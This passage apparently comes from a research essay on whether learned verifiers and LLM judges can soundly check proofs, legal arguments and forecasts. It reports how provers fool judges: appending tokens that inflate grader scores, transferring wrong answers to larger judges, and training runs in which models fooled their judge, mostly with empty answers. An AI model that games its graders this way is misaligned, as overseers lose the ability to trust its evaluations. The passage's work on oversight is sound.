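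The third premise therefore holds for proofs, even if it takes an expert to find out whether a claim is false, but it often fails for legal interpretations. Suppose a lease requires "reasonable notice" before the landlord enters, and a model generates an argument that six hours is reasonable. If a statute requires 24 hours, the claim is false. If no statute or ruling covers the case, a court may have to decide, and it may hear the same arguments as the verifier. An argument that persuades the verifier might also persuade the court, and it would then be strange to say that the argument had fooled the verifier.

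A panel of lawyers could serve as the oracle, which would make soundness relative to their majority view and to what they have read. They would have to vote without seeing the prover's argument, because otherwise the prover could change the standard as well as the verifier's verdict. Buhl and colleagues avoid some of these cases in their safety case, which covers conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and excludes any that involve value judgements.

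Suppose a model argues that a rent cap has an 80 per cent chance of reducing the number of flats to let within three years. Nothing makes this false today, and a single outcome won't make it false in three years, because an 80 per cent forecast should fail one time in five. If the city never adopts the cap, there will be no outcome.

Forecasts can be tested only in a long series. It takes about 200 independent cases to distinguish forecasts that come true 80 per cent of the time from those that come true 70 per cent of the time, with a 5 per cent risk of error either way. A guarantee for forecasts can therefore limit only the average error over many claims, which is weaker than soundness. The verifier can still check factual statements within the argument, such as how many flats disappeared after an earlier cap.

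### Whether attackers stay below the limit

Even if someone established a safe budget for a learned verifier, attackers might soon exceed it. Cryptographers deal with faster computers by lengthening the hash. Two extra bits double the number of evaluations needed to find a collision by brute force, and they add almost no computation for honest users. Learned verifiers have no comparable setting. Zhou gave larger judges the wrong answers that the 4-billion-parameter model had learned to write. A judge with 14 billion parameters still accepted 77 per cent of them, although the training hadn't used its verdicts.

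Adding judges doesn't provide a security parameter either. In one run, an answer passed only if three judges from different developers all accepted it, yet 55 per cent of the wrong answers passed. If the judges' errors had been independent, 47 per cent would still have passed, because each judge was too lenient on its own. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges carry about as much information as two independent votes.

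Provers, meanwhile, get better at writing. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, a verifier without an answer key rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from a weak model, but only 17 per cent from a strong one. Developers can train verifiers too, but this may not improve their reasoning. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) found that reinforcement learning made a judge of proofs much more accurate, but attributed this mainly to better calibration and to noticing faults of style, such as missing justifications, rather than to better mathematical reasoning.

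A verifier and a prover that come from the same model may also share blind spots. The grader in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) is built on OpenAI's o3, and it made its largest share of errors, 28.9 per cent, on solutions by o3. It often treated a false claim at the centre of a proof as a missing justification and gave partial credit.

Human reviewers are in a worse position because they can run out of time long before the prover does. OpenAI's October results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each, whereas experts may need months or years to review a major result, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

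The fourth premise is more plausible for some uses of a verifier than for others. A journal that screens submissions with a fixed model faces authors with modest budgets, most of whom aren't trying to cheat. But when a verifier supplies the reward for training, the strongest attacker is the developer's own training run. It can use a large share of the developer's computing power, and it will find any weakness that raises the reward, even if nobody intends it to. A judge that rarely errs at the start may still be fooled later in training. In a test Gupta and Joshi describe, the model ended up fooling its judge in five of ten training runs, mostly with empty answers.

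### Limits on attempts, access, length and knowledge

A developer who doesn't know how much computation it takes to fool a verifier can limit something other than computation and measure what happens within that limit.

The number of attempts is the easiest limit on a prover to control. A journal could allow each author three submissions per result. It could then publish a curve of how many false claims from named provers were accepted after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 attempts. Gupta and Joshi give two points on such a curve for software tests. An attacker with one attempt found a wrong program that passed the tests for 18.4 per cent of tasks, and an attacker that could keep trying found one for 28.5 per cent.

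Others could check a promise of this kind. If 300 false claims each get 16 attempts and none is accepted, the success rate for these provers and this kind of claim is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. However, the limit on attempts doesn't stop provers from practising on other verifiers. In Zhou's study, a judge based on Google's Gemma accepted 76 per cent of the model's wrong answers before the model was trained and 92 per cent afterwards, although the model had never received a verdict from that judge. A fair test would therefore let the provers practise first on models similar to the verifier.

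A developer deciding whether to publish a verifier or keep it behind a service could measure one curve for attackers with the weights and another for attackers who see only scores. More access doesn't guarantee a better attack. Against the Qwen step grader, the search that used the weights failed, but the training that used only scores succeeded. Someone with the weights can run both attacks, so the curve for a published verifier should be based on whichever works better.

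Length limits suit forms, exams and other settings with a fixed format. Tiwari and colleagues found that the small Skywork grader's score for flawed solutions to new problems rose from 0.31 to 0.34 when one token was added, to 0.53 with 50 and to 0.92 with 100. A developer can test very short additions exhaustively. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 ways to add one token to the end of a solution and 2.5 billion ways to add two. If the verifier rejects the solution with every one of these additions, it is sound for that solution against any prover that keeps to the limit, even one with unlimited computation.

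For some graders, a length limit makes it possible to prove a bound on how much the prover can raise the score. Suppose a grader scores each step using only the text up to that point and then averages the scores, as in one version that Shihab and Afrin study. Suppose also that a flawed solution has 10 steps with an average score of 0.5, and the prover may add at most two more at the end. Even if both get a perfect score, the average rises only to 7/12, or about 0.58. With 90 extra steps, it could reach 0.95. If the grader uses the lowest score instead of the average, extra steps at the end can't raise the result at all. These bounds hold for any added text, but they don't cover a prover that rewrites the original steps. Zhang and colleagues' theorems also limit the format and length of the prover's messages, but allow it unlimited computation.

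Assuming that the prover has limited knowledge suits a different use, in which someone asks a model for help in good faith. This user mainly needs to know how often the verifier accepts the model's ordinary mistakes. A developer can measure that rate on typical answers, and it stays useful as long as nobody uses the verifier's verdicts to train or select the model.

The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* proposes a definition of honesty that is weaker than correctness. Roughly, a model's answers are honest if no small program with access to the model's abilities can distinguish the correct ones from the incorrect ones much better than chance. This would excuse errors that nobody could feasibly recognise, such as those in obfuscated arguments, but not errors that the model could have detected. A developer could look for violations by training small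 programs to spot the model's wrong answers on questions with known solutions. If they all failed, a better program might still succeed, so the test can refute a claim of honesty but can't prove it.

### What complexity theory can contribute

In the same agenda, UK AISI argues for using complexity theory to guide oversight, because high assurance will need formal guarantees as well as empirical observations. It expects the theory to show when an oversight protocol rewards good behaviour, when it can't work at all and how large its errors can be. UK AISI also considers every existing debate protocol insufficient in some way and lists the gaps as research problems, including how to tell whether several pieces of evidence are independent.

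Buhl and colleagues show how a formal result could be useful without soundness on every claim. They restrict the system to low-stakes work, in which a few bad decisions can do only limited damage, and keep training it while people use it. The total loss compared with a well-behaved system then grows at most in proportion to

ρ · k · √T,

where ρ is the largest loss from one decision, k is the delay before retraining and T is the number of time steps. If the system runs 100 times as long, the bound on its total loss grows only tenfold. The result assumes a perfect training signal, however, so it still depends on a judge that doesn't reward false answers.

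*Trust but Verify* objects to the analogy itself, describing language models as "imperfect agents operating over a noisy channel rather than computationally bounded reasoners". On this view, complexity theory describes the wrong limitation, because more computing time wouldn't give a verifier the knowledge it lacks.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues against treating a model's verdicts as the truth. It describes a system in which one language model rewrote a judge's instructions and the best-scoring version was kept. In an early prototype, the rewriting removed what the judge was supposed to grade against, and the judge returned prose without any ratings. The paper recommends that a mechanical rejection override a model's approval, but never the reverse. This rule can't increase the soundness error, because it only removes texts from those the model would have accepted. It may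 lower completeness if the mechanical checks reject good arguments.

Both criticisms are right about current models and are good reasons not to quote a soundness theorem as if it described one. But they don't affect the impossibility results. A perfect judge could imitate a worse one by adding errors, so if no protocol can check a thousand-question review with ten questions to a perfect judge, none can do it with ten questions to a worse one.
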